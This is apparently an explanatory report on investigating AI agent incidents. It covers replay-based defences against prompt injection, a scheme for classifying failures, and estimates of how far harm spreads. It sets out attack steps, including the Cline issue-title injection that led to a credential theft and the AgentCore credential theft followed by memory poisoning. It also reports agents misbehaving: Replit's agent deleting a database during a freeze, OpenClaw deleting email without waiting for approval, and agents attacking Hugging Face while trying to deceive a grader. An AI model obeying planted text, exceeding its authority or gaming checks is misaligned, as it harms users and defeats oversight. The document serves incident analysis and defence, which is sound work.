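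Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on the shop tasks from τ-bench, as adapted in DoomArena, a framework for testing agents against security threats. They used a strong attacker that could follow the conversation and rewrite product data. CausalArmor reduced attack success from 89% to 4%, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 74% to 71% and made responses take 1.38 times as long. AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time in its developers' tests. AgentSentry made harmless tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens.

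A guard with a 20% false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate, but that rate matters less to an investigator, who already knows that something harmful happened and needs to test one action. The investigator can also replay each condition twenty times instead of once.

### Influence and authority

The tests measure whether content influenced an action, not whether the user wanted that influence. Ahad and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without supplying the account number. The agent looks up the number, so the payment depends on the lookup result, although the user still chose the recipient. If a planted instruction changes the recipient to Mallory, the payment also depends on a tool result, but nobody with authority chose Mallory.

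To separate the two, Ahad and colleagues wrote 24 cases in which they moved one necessary value, such as an account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect stayed the same. They then computed CausalArmor's score, which they reconstructed from the published formulas because the code was not available. The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both scoring models. At the default threshold, the harmless change could turn a permitted action into a flagged one in 20 cases with one model and 18 with the other.

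They also tested versions in which the action was unauthorized. These scored as more attack-like on average, so the score does carry information about threats. But the harmless move changed the score more, on average, than making the action unauthorized did. A threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm missed 75% of the unauthorized actions with one model and 62.5% with the other.

AttriGuard is designed to let facts through and block only commands. On the same 24 cases, it blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. It did not reliably tell the two apart here, but the difference is not statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often. More of the unauthorized calls reappeared exactly in the second run and so never reached the judging model. Among the calls that did reach it, the judging model was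 stricter with unauthorized ones. AttriGuard performed better in complete runs of 14 other tasks with a conflicting instruction in the content, reducing unauthorized outcomes from 17 to 2 of 70 runs.

The cases are few and constructed, so they can't be used to estimate how often the problem arises at real companies. But for the invoice agent, it arises with every bill. The clerk wrote only "pay the invoices", so the payee and the amount always come from ingested content, and removing an invoice also removes its payment when the agent is working as intended.

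The investigator therefore needs both the replay and the list of tools, recipients and purposes that the clerk approved. That list includes paying the supplier named on the invoice but not forwarding the mailbox. When the replay shows that the invoice caused the forwarding, and the list shows that the task did not call for it, the investigator has established both parts of a control-hijacking error.

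### Wrong text and planted values

Replay is much less useful when the agent stayed within its task. Suppose the document reader returns 14,000 for a bill of 1,400. The agent will probably pay 14,000 in every replay with the invoice intact, pay nothing with the invoice removed, and pay 14,000 with any instructions in the invoice neutralised. A forged invoice with the fraudster's account number would give the same pattern. In both cases the agent relied on the invoice information it received, as it should, but that information was false. Replay cannot show that the information was false or whether anyone falsified it deliberately.

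Zhang and colleagues met this limit when they designed attacks to defeat AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also got past AgentSentry, and both planted a false recipient as ordinary-looking data. They explain that replay "does not adjudicate the truth of a plausible field value". An instruction to change the payee is easier to expose. If an invoice contains the supplier's real account number and a note telling the agent to use another one, the agent should use the real number once the note is neutralised.

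When the only planted content is a false figure, the evidence has to come from outside the run. The company can compare the figure with earlier invoices or call the supplier on a phone number it already had. To detect a misread total, someone has to compare it with the original page.

False statements in a reply or report are harder to trace to ingested content. All three systems test tool calls, and He and colleagues exclude attacks that work only through text, such as a planted passage that makes an agent write a biased review of a paper. An investigator could still choose one claim in a market report, replay the run with and without a given web page, and count how often the claim recurs in each case. The wording will vary between runs, so the investigator has to decide which sentences make the same claim. If the claim disappears when the page is removed, the page was its source, but the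 agent might have summarized a legitimate page badly.

### Several causes at once

Removing one document at a time can give misleading results when two documents contribute to the action. Suppose that two invoices carry the same planted line and either is enough to make the agent forward the mailbox. Removing one changes nothing, so neither appears to have caused the action. Now suppose that one email contains the instruction, another falsely states that the finance department has approved it, and the agent obeys only if it has read both. Removing either email stops the action, so each appears to be fully responsible.

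Shah handles joint causes with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Shah applies it to the steps of a run, but it works in the same way for documents. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the harmful action when only the documents in the set *S* are present. A document's share is the average of

*v*(*S* with the document) − *v*(*S* without it)

over every order in which one could add the documents. If the agent needs both emails, each gets a share of one half. In a simulated run that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong, Shah's tool gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about 0. Their sum, 0.909, was close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on such simulations, where the answer was known in advance.

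The shares don't show how many documents the company has to remove. Two invoices that are each sufficient on their own get one half each, just as the two emails do, but the company has to remove both invoices and only one of the emails. With only two suspect documents, it is clearer to replay all four combinations (neither, the first, the second and both) and report the four rates. At 20 replays each, that takes 80 runs, and every further document doubles the number.

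Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to spread influence across several passages so that no single one stands out. They think this is hard to do in ordinary language, where an instruction tends to concentrate in one place, and suggest testing groups of passages together. AgentSentry's failures on longer tasks are a reason to run these tests when an agent has read many documents from the same sender.

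### Finding the faulty step when nobody attacked

If the investigator has no suspect document, they need to find the step where the run went wrong. That step often comes before the one that does the damage. For example, the call that pays 14,000 may only carry out what an earlier step made inevitable.

Having a language model read the trace takes the least effort, but it is unreliable. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the faulty step. According to Shah, the best method in 2025 named the exact step in only about 14% of cases.

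*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with AgentScope, which turns the trace into a graph showing each step's purpose and action. A model checks the graph for ten kinds of failure, such as an action that contradicts the preceding reasoning. AgentScope then chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome. Bi and colleagues tested it on the Who&When runs and AgentErrata, their own set of 303 runs, against two methods from 2025. In one, the model reads the whole trace at once, and in the other it reads step by step. The table shows how often each method found the exact step without being given the correct solution to the task. All the results shown use DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that gave AgentScope its best results.

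| Method | Who&When, automatically generated agents | Who&When, hand-built agents | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 27.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Step by step | 34.1% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| AgentScope | 36.5% | 25.9% | 35.0% |

AgentScope has an advantage on AgentErrata partly because Bi and colleagues made that set by inserting failures of the same ten kinds into successful runs. On Who&When, AgentScope did no better than the step-by-step method when both used GPT-5.1. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may find more of the faulty steps.

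Some of the apparent mistakes are disagreements about what to look for. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the decisive one. Suppose the document reader returns 14,000, the agent notices that the purchase order says 1,400, and it pays 14,000 anyway. The reader made the first mistake, but the decisive one may be that the agent didn't act on the discrepancy. An investigator trying to prevent a repeat would want to know about both.

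A tool that identifies the right step a third of the time can still produce a shortlist of steps to check. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope came within three steps of the fault in 54% of the AgentErrata runs. In a sample of 20 runs, it took from 25 seconds for a 4-step trace to about 12 minutes for a 120-step trace. Checking the invoice agent's four steps by hand is quicker and more reliable.

Replay can then test the steps on the shortlist. Shah has the agent remake one decision, lets the run continue from there, and repeats this many times. Early decisions can appear important merely because remaking them also changes everything that follows. Shah therefore looks for the last step where remaking the decision still measurably changes how often the run fails, and the failure is settled after that step.

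*CausalFlow* (2026) tests a step more directly, by correcting it. A language model proposes *K* small corrections, and the software re-runs everything after the step with each one. The step scores 1 if at least one correction leads to success and 0 otherwise. This rule is lenient because correcting a later step may rescue a run even if that step didn't cause the failure, and trying more corrections makes a score of 1 more likely.

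For the overpayment, the investigator should replace the document reader's result of 14,000 with 1,400 and replay the remaining steps 20 times. Having the agent decide again without this change would not help, because it would receive 14,000 every time. If the agent pays 1,400 in all 20 runs, the reader's error accounts for the overpayment. If it still pays 14,000 in some of them, something after the reader is also going wrong, and repairing the reader alone will not prevent another overpayment.

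## Classifying documented incidents

Once the replays and the comparisons with source documents are finished, the investigator has to reach a verdict. Analysts of published incidents have to reach one too, usually without a trace, from court papers, company statements and outsiders' reconstructions. Asking the same four questions each time keeps the verdicts comparable:

1. Did the harm run through content that someone relied on, or through an action the agent took? If a person relied on wrong content, the error is corrupted output, and only the question about an attacker remains.
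2. Was the action within the task? If it was, and a value in it was wrong, the error is again corrupted output.
3. If the action was outside the task, would it have happened without the ingested content? If not, the error is control hijacking. If so, it is an unprompted harmful action.
4. Was there an attacker? If someone planted the content behind a corrupted-output error, the case is also outcome manipulation. A hijacking remains a hijacking either way, but the answer determines whether there is anyone to pursue.

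As with the grid, the questions apply to one harmful act at a time and can be answered "not known". They apply only when the agent made an error. An agent that competently carries out a malicious user's request has made neither kind of error.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes many public cases by similar rules. It records separately whether the agent acted or a person acted on its output, how the event became public, and whether a real party suffered a consequence ("realized harm"). The registry includes several of the cases below, and its labels sometimes differ from the verdicts here.

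### Wrong content that people relied on

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the week, but the airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

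Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia on 14 February 2024. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The individual fares and taxes listed in the ruling give a difference of 670.88, so two slips in the arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars.)

The evidence is unusually good for a dispute over such a small sum. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which linked to a page stating the opposite rule, and an Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and found that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

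The Air Canada case is a corrupted-output error. Moffatt was harmed by relying on the chatbot's answer, answering such questions was the chatbot's job, and nothing suggests that anyone had planted the false rule. The cause of the wrong answer is unknown. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have followed a fixed script. An analyst could therefore leave the case out of a list of AI incidents. A chatbot that only answers questions is also not an agent in the strict sense, though an agent that answers customers can make the same error.

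The second case involves more money, but the evidence about the AI system's role is weaker. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave the consultancy Deloitte a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, reviewed an IT system used to administer welfare. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references". It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. Deloitte later refunded more than 97,000 dollars.

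Rudge's complaint was easy to check because anyone can look up a reference. The department, DEWR, later released emails in which a journalist passes on an academic's concerns, with page numbers. One concern was about a book that the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. The department confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. Accounting Times reported that the department also said the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed.

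It is less certain that a language model invented the references. The corrected version of the report discloses that Deloitte used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) adds that the firm used them for "traceability and documentation gaps", which sounds like work in which a model might supply references. Language models are also known to invent works with plausible titles. But Accounting Times noted that Deloitte had not confirmed the cause of the mistakes. In its letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" but did not mention AI.

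The client received and published false content in a report it had paid for, and there is no sign of an attacker. This makes the case one of corrupted output, whoever wrote the references. If a consultant invented them without a model's help, it is not an AI incident.

### The Cline release

The compromise of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, in early 2026 is the best-documented case of a clear hijacking that caused actual harm. EchoLeak was an equally clear hijacking, but nobody has documented harm to a customer.

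Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to new issues. The surrounding program pasted each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

Three people or teams with first-hand evidence have described what happened next. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. The company gave its own account in Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered deleted material from a public archive of GitHub activity. Together they suggest this sequence:

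1. On 28 January an account called glthub-actions opened an issue. Its title told the agent to install a helper package before continuing its work. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".
2. Installing the package ran a script inside it, so a stranger's code was now running on the agent's machine.
3. That machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. The stranger's code replaced files in the cache.
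4. The nightly job loaded the altered files, which gave the intruder the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.
5. On 17 February someone used one of those credentials to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, on the user's machine.

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. Cline found no other change in the package and reported that nobody had accessed users' data. The loss was therefore unwanted software on the machines of everyone who installed that version, plus the clean-up. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the attack, partly because the same account had tried a different flaw on another company's test project a day earlier.

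Installing a stranger's package was plainly outside the agent's task, because the developers had allowed it to run commands only to deal with issues. Nobody has published the agent's trace or replayed the run without the title, so the evidence that the title caused the installation is indirect. Khan tried similar titles on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command every time. The command in the real issue also contained a 40-character code identifying one altered copy of Cline's software, which an agent could hardly have produced without reading the title.

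The middle of the sequence is the least certain part. Cline explains how an attacker could have used the issue agent to reach the credentials, but does not say outright that the intruder did so. Khan noticed nightly jobs failing between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Cacheract, a cache-attack tool Khan had published. Khan considered it unclear whether the intruder had come in through the issue agent, but called this "the most obvious path". Bargury, who had the recovered issue, attributes the theft to the account behind it with high confidence, though the scripts the package downloaded are gone. The right classification is control hijacking by an attacker, though there is a small chance that the credential leaked some other way.

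Human mistakes also contributed to the harm. Khan contacted the company four more times, directly or through other channels, without getting a useful reply, and then published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left the stolen one active. Deleting the right one would have protected the users. These mistakes don't change the classification, because the hijacking only has to be one cause of the harm.

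### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software development service Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, even though the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues count the lost data as realized harm. By their account, the agent was working on a coding task the user had given it and issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one.

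The agent caused the harm through an action, the deletion, which the freeze had put outside its task. The published description mentions no attacker and no ingested text that told the agent to delete anything. The best classification is therefore an unprompted harmful action. The known instructions about the deletion came from the user and forbade it, so the agent was disobeying its user rather than obeying someone else.

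Two other verdicts are possible. If the agent wrongly believed that the database was empty or only a test copy, an analyst could compare the deletion to the misread invoice, as a normal command with one wrong value. That would be persuasive if the agent had been free to delete databases, but it was not supposed to change any during the freeze.

The other possibility is that an error message set off the deletion, which would be a hijacking without an attacker. Similarly, a notice about a full mailbox might lead the invoice agent to delete old mail. In either case, "unprompted" would still be the better description if the message contained no request.

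### Recommendations that someone has biased

Hidden text can also subtly influence an assistant's advice. Suppose the invoice agent reads a courier's brochure containing a hidden instruction for AI assistants to remember that firm as the most reliable, and saves this to its memory. A month later, the clerk asks which courier the company should use. The agent recommends the firm, and the clerk books a delivery.

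Saving the note was a control-hijacking error because the hidden line caused a tool call that nobody had asked for. The recommendation a month later was a corrupted-output error because it was within the task and the clerk relied on it. It was also outcome manipulation because of the planted note. If the agent had read the brochure while comparing couriers and saved nothing, only the outcome manipulation would remain.

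An analyst using OWASP's list of agent risks could reasonably label the recommendation differently without disputing any of the facts. In the version of the list that Kumar and colleagues apply, "agent goal hijack" covers any attacker's content that redirects an agent's "objective, decisions, or action path". Choosing a courier is a decision, so the recommendation qualifies as a hijack. It also qualifies as memory poisoning, since stored content affected later reasoning.

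It is also hard to show that a planted note caused a particular recommendation, because the agent might have made it anyway. Suppose the agent recommends the courier in 140 of 200 replays with the note in its memory and in 90 of 200 without it. The 95% Wilson intervals are 63% to 76% and 38% to 52%, so the note clearly has an effect. With only 20 replays of each kind and the same proportions (14 and 9), the intervals would be 48% to 85% and 26% to 66%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

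Even the larger test does not establish what happened to this clerk. About 90 of the 140 recommendations made with the note would have occurred without it, so the chance that the note caused any one of them is about 50 in 140, or 36%, assuming that it never dissuaded the agent from recommending the courier. The question about cause may therefore have to be answered "not known" for a single customer, even though the courier has almost certainly gained business through the manipulation across a thousand customers.

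### Package names that a model invents

Programmers and coding agents install packages by name, and language models sometimes suggest packages that do not exist. Because models often repeat the same wrong answer, an attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the names it invents and register one of them. Anyone who later follows the same suggestion will install the attacker's code.

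A 2024 record in the registry seems to describe a test of this idea. Kumar and colleagues label it a research demonstration in which people acted on an AI's output. They mark the harm as realized, citing more than 30,000 authentic downloads and the package's use in company repositories. Whether downloading a researcher's test package is a harm is debatable, but the figures suggest that a malicious package could spread widely by the same route.

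Without the attacker, the model would still have invented the name, but the installation would have failed with an error message and done no harm. The incident is best classified as a corrupted-output error that led to the installation of ordinary malicious software. It is not outcome manipulation, because the attacker exploited the model's choice of name but did not influence it.

Small changes to the incident would change that classification. If the agent looked up the package before installing it and went ahead because of the attacker's reassuring description, that would be outcome manipulation, because planted content affected a choice within the task. If the package also contained instructions to copy the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent followed them, that further act would be control hijacking.

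The agent in the Cline case also installed a hostile package with the same kind of command, but the package's name came from a different source, which a trace can often identify. A name that first appears in something the agent read suggests planted text, while the model probably invented one that first appears in its own writing. Even a name the agent read may not have been planted, though. Company repositories had used the package from the 2024 record, so an agent could have copied the name from an honest project whose developers had trusted a model's suggestion.

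### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest of these cases to classify, because the agents read a great deal of text from other agents that encouraged them. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent attacks a target program through one specified flaw and retrieves a secret string. Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July one left a request for help in a shared store of software packages, and others found it.

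By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the exercises. They believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the strings, though OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and they began looking for ways to deceive it. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next two days about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find clues about the grader.

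OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data and credentials. The attack was clearly outside the task, and some agents noted this in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Whether the messages caused the agents to join is a harder question. The messages count as ingested content, and Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They also had a model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It recorded these motives, among others, and an agent could have several:

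| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| A direct assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents were pursuing their own goals, not just following orders. But many of them learned from the message board that an attack on Hugging Face was under way and might help them. Wijk and colleagues also doubt that a single agent of similar ability could have reached several of the group's milestones. The board therefore contributed to the harm even where agents received no orders through it.

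One exchange that OpenAI describes comes closer to a hijacking. An agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. The order of events suggests that the message changed what the agent did, although the agent might have set aside its doubts without it. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, so the messages did not always have this effect.

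A counterfactual replay could test this by restoring the hesitant agent and leaving out the "GO". Wijk and colleagues could not run one because they had no access to the research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it.

The classification depends on whether the analyst treats the whole group or each agent as the system. If the group is one system, its messages resemble an agent's notes to itself, and the break-in is an unprompted harmful action. OpenAI describes the break-in similarly, as dangerous actions "that no human directed". If each agent is classified separately, messages from the other agents are outside input. The agent that waited for "GO" probably made a control-hijacking error, and the agent that first asked for help on the board did not. The cause is unknown for most of the other agents.

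It makes sense to record the incident as an unprompted harmful action, with separate entries for agents that first refused a message and then complied with it. The entries should also identify the agents that pressed others to join, because they behaved somewhat like attackers. For the same reason, the record should say "outside attacker: none" rather than "attacker: none", which would be misleading. "Attacker: yes" could send an investigator looking for a nonexistent criminal.

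News reports also use "hijack" for what agents do to other people's systems, which can add to the confusion. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a German wiki over three months. "Hijack" in this headline refers to what the agents did to the wiki, not to something they read taking control of them.

### Where two analysts could disagree

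Careful analysts could reach different verdicts in several of these cases, for the reasons below.

| Case | Verdict | Defensible alternative | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Corrupted output | The same error, but not an AI incident | How the chatbot produced its answer |
| Deloitte | Corrupted output | A consultant's mistake | The drafts and the model's logs |
| Cline | Control hijacking | An ordinary intrusion, if the credential leaked another way | The agent's trace from 28 January |
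| Replit | Unprompted harmful action | Corrupted output, or hijacking without an attacker | The trace and the exact wording of the freeze |
| Biased recommendation | Outcome manipulation | Control hijacking, by OWASP's wording | A written rule about redirected decisions |
| Invented package name | Corrupted output, then malicious software | Outcome manipulation | Whether the agent read the attacker's description before installing |
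| Hugging Face | Unprompted harmful action by the group | Control hijacking of some of the agents | A rule about what counts as one agent, and replays without the messages |

The disagreements over Deloitte, Cline and the invented package name are about facts, and better records could settle them. Analysts can settle the biased recommendation case only by agreeing on a definition, and more evidence would not help. The Replit and Hugging Face cases need both better records and an agreed definition. A full trace from Replit might show that an error message triggered the deletion, but analysts would still have to decide whether a message that contains no instruction can hijack an agent.

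Analysts can also disagree about an incident's other labels. A registry entry that seems to describe the Cline case classes it as a responsible disclosure, meaning a vulnerability that became public through a researcher's or vendor's report. That fits Khan's role, but an intruder also used the stolen credential, so "in the wild" would be just as reasonable. The choice affects any later count of real attacks but doesn't change whether the agent was hijacked.

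Kumar and colleagues flag records in which the agent's role is debatable. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the registry does not measure how often two people working separately would agree. A company can measure this on its own incidents by having two people answer the four questions separately and then compare verdicts. It should keep the answers as well as the verdicts so that, if it later adopts OWASP's definition of a hijack, for instance, it can reclassify the courier recommendation without investigating it again.

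## Estimating how far the harm can spread

The blast radius of a failure is the systems, data and people it can harm before someone stops it. The investigator needs a rough estimate of it within hours, often before running any replays, to decide what to shut down first. At the company with the invoice agent, the bank statement and mail log may show only part of the harm. The document reader that turned 1,400 into 14,000 may have misread other bills, and whoever got the agent to forward the mailbox may have used the agent for something worse.

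### Two different sums

A wrong output does harm only when a person or another system relies on it. The expected number of harms is therefore *N* × *e* × *u*, where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *u* is the share that people use without checking. Suppose a company's agents produce 50,000 outputs a week, 1 in 1,000 is wrong, and people use 10% unchecked (these numbers are invented). That gives 50 wrong outputs and 5 harms a week. Nobody chose which outputs would be wrong, so most of the harms will be of typical size. If each costs as much as the overpayment of 12,600, the company loses 63,000 a week until someone notices.

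The harm from a hijack depends first on how many agents read the planted text and what share of them follow it. If 200 agents read one planted document and 2% follow it, the attacker has four compromised agents. Each one counts as a possible loss of *W*, the value of the most valuable thing it can reach, rather than the value of its usual work. The invoice agent usually pays bills of about 1,400, but an attacker who controls it can try to pay out the account's whole balance or copy years of correspondence, and will pick whichever is worth most. If *W* is 100,000 for all four agents, the loss could be 400,000.

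An average value of *W* can be misleading. Suppose that 199 of the 200 agents can each reach 5,000 and the last can reach 2 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × (199 × 5,000 + 2,000,000), or 59,900, and two thirds of that comes from the last agent. There is a 98% chance that this agent ignores the document, in which case the company loses about 20,000 on average. Otherwise, the company loses over 2 million. The investigator should check that agent's trace first.

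The estimate of five wrong outputs a week has a similar weakness, because errors often share a cause. If a supplier's new invoice layout confuses the document reader, it may misread every bill in that layout. If 300 such bills arrived in a week and 10% were used unchecked, there would be 30 harms. Other companies that use the same reader are exposed to the same defect. If a thousand companies each suffered five harms a week, the total would be 5,000, but each company would see only its own five.

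An unprompted harmful action can also affect anything the agent's permissions cover, but nobody steers it towards the most valuable target. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an incident on 23 February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. The agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed a very large inbox, and it began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The damage in such a case depends mainly on how fast the agent acts and how long it takes someone to stop it. An agent deleting two messages a second would delete 600 in five minutes. SmarterArticles also reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their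 users' authority in 19.2% of test runs.

### How a hijack grows

The figure of four compromised agents assumes that each agent reads the document once. If an agent saves the planted text in its memory, it will read the text again in later sessions. Microsoft's testers often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning in this way, and needed only one successful injection for the agent to keep the instructions in later sessions. If an agent that has saved the text has a 2% chance of obeying it in each session, the chance that it obeys at least once in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If all 200 agents had saved the text, about 173 of them would obey it within 100 sessions. The true number would probably be lower, because some agents may ignore the text every time.

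Agents that exchange messages can also pass the instructions to one another. If each compromised agent sends them to *k* others and a share *f* of those obey, it compromises *R* = *kf* more agents. When *R* is below 1, the final total is the starting number divided by 1 − *R*. With *k* = 10 and *f* = 2%, *R* is 0.2 and the four agents become five. With *k* = 60 and the same *f*, *R* is 1.2, and the spread can continue until few unaffected agents are left.

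The value of *f* may be higher for messages between agents that work together than for a document from an unknown source. Microsoft added "inter-agent trust escalation" to its taxonomy for cases in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or exaggerates its permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check. A compromised agent with few permissions might then get another agent to act for it, so an estimate based only on the first agent's permissions would be too low.

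An attacker who has copied an agent's credentials can use them from another computer and no longer needs the agent to obey. The agent's trace will not record what the attacker does next, but the cloud provider's logs may. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* gives a rule for spotting this on Amazon's agent platform. Agents there normally contact only a few services, so if an agent's credentials appear in a call to a service that manages permissions or secrets, someone has probably stolen them.

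### The AgentCore finding

On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform on which companies run their own agents. The attack combined stolen credentials, access to other agents and poisoned memory. Zenity is the security firm co-founded by Michael Bargury, who reconstructed the Cline attack. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it had announced a security product for AgentCore the previous December (Zenity, 2025).

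Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, describes the steps:

1. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for fetching web addresses. In the chat, they asked it to fetch an internal address and send the result to their own server.
2. The internal address belonged to a metadata service, which supplies each agent with temporary credentials for its role (the set of permissions attached to it). The agent did as they asked, so the researchers now had its credentials.
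3. They used the credentials outside the platform. The default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region, including other agents.
4. They wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory. The entries told those agents to fetch an address under the attacker's control before every reply and to follow the instructions they found there.

The default role's permissions determined how far the researchers could get.

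| What the role allowed | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| List log groups | Found every agent and memory store in the region |
| Read software images | Downloaded the source code of all the agents |
| Invoke agents | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| List users, sessions and events | Read users' private conversations |
| Create and delete events | Altered conversation histories and long-term memories |
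| Read secrets | Obtained keys for connected services |

The false memories remain after the stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours. An employee could keep talking to a familiar company assistant while it takes instructions from the attacker before each reply.

The first agent made neither kind of error, because its own user typed the request. The agents with altered memories were hijacked, because a stored memory is ingested content. An attacker might also be able to take the first step through planted text. AWS warned, in a bulletin about a different flaw in the same family of tools, that instructions on a web page could make an agent send a request through an attacker's server and so reveal a stored credential.

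Broad roles greatly increase the earlier estimate. Suppose the 200 agents all run in one AWS account and region. If each agent's role is limited to its own resources, the attacker can expect to control about four agents. If they all have the broad default role and the planted document tells them to hand over their credentials, one success exposes all 200. The chance that at least one agent follows the document is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%, so the expected number within reach is about 196.

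Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported a similar problem to AWS on 17 November 2025, more than a month before Zenity's first report. AWS's starter toolkit created roles that applied across a whole account. To change another agent's memory, an attacker still needed its identifier, but Unit 42 found the identifier inside the agent's downloadable software image. The roles also let an agent use every code interpreter in the account. These interpreters run code with their own permissions, which may exceed the agent's.

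Amazon does not dispute that the roles were broad. It told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". AWS gives a similar warning about the policies its command-line tool creates. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, any code or actor inside an agent's virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials, so customers should limit what the role may do. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson, responding to Zenity's research, called this "expected and documented behavior".

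AWS nevertheless made the metadata service harder to query in February 2026, though in April it closed Zenity's report about that service as "informative". Zenity found the default role unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had stopped the role from invoking other agents, reading private conversations or fetching secrets from AWS's store.

Zenity and AWS disagree mostly about whether the broad access was a vulnerability or a setting that customers should have changed. The answer may decide who is responsible, but it doesn't change the blast radius. The published accounts describe researchers' tests, so the finding is a hazard in the OECD's sense. A company investigating a real incident on AgentCore should check which permissions its agent had at the time, since the current default may be narrower.

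### Whether a hijack always reaches further

For a single agent, there is a good argument that the worst hijack is at least as harmful as the worst error. A hijacked agent can make any call its credentials allow, including every wrong payment it might have made by accident.

This does not hold for totals, because errors can affect many agents at once and continue for weeks without an attacker. The 5 harms a week in the first calculation depended on people checking 90% of the outputs. If the outputs instead trigger payments automatically, all 50 wrong ones do harm. At 12,600 each, they cost 630,000 a week, more than the 400,000 from the four hijacked agents.

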